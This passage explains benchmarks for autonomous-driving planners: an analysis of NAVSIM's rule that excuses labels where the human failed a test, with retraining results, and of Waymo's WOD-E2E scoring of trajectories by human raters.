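
Guo and colleagues then checked whether the released planner still scored good lane keeping above bad. They used the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random passing candidate a better lane-keeping score than a random failing one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On test scenes in which the human had failed lane keeping, the median AUC was 0.7095. On scenes in which the human had passed and about as many candidates failed, it was 0.9807. A second planner, Hydra-MDP, whose published settings use the same label file, showed a similar gap (0.6627 against 0.9761).

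The excused scenes may have been harder in general, but that explains little of the gap. Guo and colleagues compared the network's lane-keeping predictions with its predictions of which candidates would leave the road, whose labels the rule had never changed. The lane-keeping predictions were much worse relative to the off-road predictions on the excused scenes than on the matched ones.

A stronger check is to change the labels and train again. Guo and colleagues trained three versions of the released planner for another 300 steps. The first kept the published labels. The second left out the lane-keeping label, or any other excused label, wherever the human had failed that test. The third used the labels from before the rule was applied. They repeated each version with three random seeds, and the table gives the range across seeds.

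| Result on test scenes | Published labels | Excused labels left out | Labels without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC where the human failed lane keeping | 0.711–0.718 | 0.720–0.731 | 0.824–0.840 |
| Lane keeping, rule off | 86.1–86.2 | 86.4 | 87.0–87.1 |
| Consistency between plans | 78.4–79.6 | 78.3–79.3 | 76.3–76.9 |
| Overall score, rule off | 86.2–86.5 | 86.4–86.5 | 86.0–86.3 |
| Overall score, rule on | 89.7–90.0 | 89.9–90.0 | 89.5–89.8 |

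Removing the excuse rule from the labels made the planner clearly better at recognising poor lane keeping. The planner also kept its lane more often, especially in scenes where the human had failed one of the tests. Its lane-keeping score rose by 2.5 to 3.5 points in those scenes, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 elsewhere. Its trajectories in those scenes also moved 5 to 8 cm further from the human's on average.

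But the overall score didn't distinguish between the two sets of labels. Even with the rule switched off, the differences for the three seeds were −0.25, −0.21 and +0.10 points, none distinguishable from zero. The weights help explain this, because lane keeping and consistency each make up 2/16 of the average. The planner gained about 0.9 points on lane keeping, which added 0.11 points to the overall score, and lost about 2.3 on consistency, which subtracted 0.29. A researcher who looked only at the overall score would conclude that the labels made no difference.

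Guo and colleagues don't establish why consistency fell. They also started from a network that had already learned from the excused labels, and 300 steps is a short time to unlearn them, though the pattern was the same after 530 steps. Training from scratch could produce a larger difference.

### Leaving the test out

If the human's failure means that a test can't be used to judge a scene properly, it is accurate to leave out the excused label, since giving a passing label means claiming something that nobody has checked.

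Abstaining would change the benchmark's own score little. Leaving out a multiplied test has the same effect as setting it to 1, and leaving out an averaged test changes the score only slightly. Suppose the human failed lane keeping and the planner fails only the consistency test. The excuse rule gives the planner 14/16, or 0.875, while dropping lane keeping from the average gives 12/14, or 0.857. The difference is larger in training, because each label is a separate target and 16,384 passing labels teach the network that anything is acceptable in that scene.

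Abstaining raised lane keeping by a modest 0.2 to 0.3 points over all test scenes, with no clear improvement in the scenes where the human had failed. This is plausible, because abstaining removes a misleading training signal without providing a correct one. It also didn't clearly lower consistency.

The right treatment depends on why the human failed, but NAVSIM records only that the human scored zero. If the human simply made a mistake, the original labels should stand. If the map was wrong, abstaining is better. If the human was passing a lorry, the ideal label would excuse candidates that also pass it and would fail the rest, but none of the three versions does this.

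Dropping the rule altogether would also cause problems. In 1,589 training scenes, all 16,384 candidate trajectories would then fail a disqualifying test, so the labels couldn't help the planner choose among them. The most likely causes of such widespread failure are a labelling error or a car that was already in the wrong place when the scene began.

The labels are also not fully reproducible. On a newer Intel processor, the same program produced different labels for all 4,992 scenes that Guo and colleagues tried. In a typical scene, about half the entries changed. Making the numerical library use the older processor's routines restored the published labels in all but one scene. It would be sensible to check that a zero for the human drive also appears on a different computer before interpreting it as bad driving.

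### Asking people to rate the alternatives

Waymo's benchmark, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), uses human judgement of the trajectories themselves as its standard, so it doesn't need an excuse rule. It contains 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each, chosen for rare events such as a rider falling off a scooter or a flock of birds on the road. Rule-based scores work badly for such scenes because they require the exact position of every hazard, which is hard to give for a flock of birds, and because they penalise a car that leaves the road to avoid a crash.

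For each scene, trained raters find the moment when the driver has to make a decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds, and software reduces these to about a dozen varied ones. The raters pick three, at least one of which should be good, and score them from 0 to 10. Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together.

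A planner's trajectory then gets the score of a rated trajectory if it stays close enough to it. At normal road speeds, "close enough" means within 1 m sideways and 4 m forwards or backwards after three seconds, and within 1.8 m and 7.2 m after five. Outside those limits the score falls steeply:

score = rating × 0.1^(x − 1)

where x is the error divided by the limit. The lowest possible score is 4. A planner that misses a 10-point trajectory by 1.4 times the limit at both moments is already down to that minimum.

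Xu and colleagues compared these rater scores with average distance error for 19 submitted planners and found only a mild relationship. One planner had among the smallest distances but a much lower rater score than most. The challenge rules in Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* define the distance as the gap to the highest-rated trajectory, and *FROST-Drive* (2026) describes it the same way. If the 19 distances follow those rules, the comparison is only weak evidence that closeness to the recorded drive is a poor guide.

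The supplement to *WOD-E2E* reports a more useful test, in which Waymo's researchers ran the rated trajectories in a simulator with reacting traffic and compared them on collisions, staying on the road, progress and similar measures. The trajectory that raters scored highest also did best in the simulator 82% of the time, while the trajectory with the smallest distance error did best 51% of the time. That distance is presumably measured from the recorded drive, because if it were measured from the top-rated trajectory, that trajectory would always have a distance of zero and the two figures would be the same. If so, the trajectory closest to the recording did best in the simulator only about half the time.

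This supports the raters, although the standard is a little awkward. According to the supplement, rigid rules misjudge justified manoeuvres such as leaving the road, yet the simulator it uses to confirm their ratings counts leaving the road as a fault.

### How the recorded drive scores

The recorded drive can also be scored against the rated trajectories, and Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) report in *Poutine* that it averages 8.13 on the 479 validation scenes. Their planner, trained to imitate recorded driving, reached 8.12 before any training on the ratings. One safety or legal fault lowers a trajectory's score by two points, so 8.13 is close to the average for trajectories with one such fault in every scene.

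The recorded drives' average score of 8.13 may understate how well people drove. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) points out that the scoring doesn't use the recorded trajectory as a reference, so a good drive loses points whenever it isn't close to one of the three rated trajectories. A driver who matched a 10-point trajectory in 69% of scenes and got the minimum of 4 in the rest would also average about 8.13, even if every drive was excellent.

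The published average of 8.13 also includes scenes in which the "expert" was Waymo's own software. Xu and colleagues say that the recordings come from "a mixture of autonomous and manual driving", and the average doesn't separate the two. It therefore can't show how close human drivers come to the best available choice.

Planners have since matched the recorded drive's score. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports 8.135 on the hidden test scenes, up from 8.079 for the best earlier published method. But the recorded drive scored its 8.13 on the validation scenes, and the test scenes may be harder. Rowe and colleagues' imitation planner scored 8.12 on the validation scenes and 7.91 on the test scenes. If the recorded drive's score fell by a similar amount, the newest planner would be ahead of it.

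Raters make mistakes too. In one scene from *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, the recorded car yields to a cyclist but the trajectory rated 10 doesn't. In another, the recorded car waits at a junction while the top-rated trajectory creeps forward into the path of crossing traffic. In a third, a planner heading for the edge of the road on a bend got full marks because it was still within the distance limits of a good trajectory. These failures were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the recorded drive is better. Waymo could find out by having raters score the recorded drives alongside the alternatives, without telling them which is which, and by reporting manual and autonomous drives separately.
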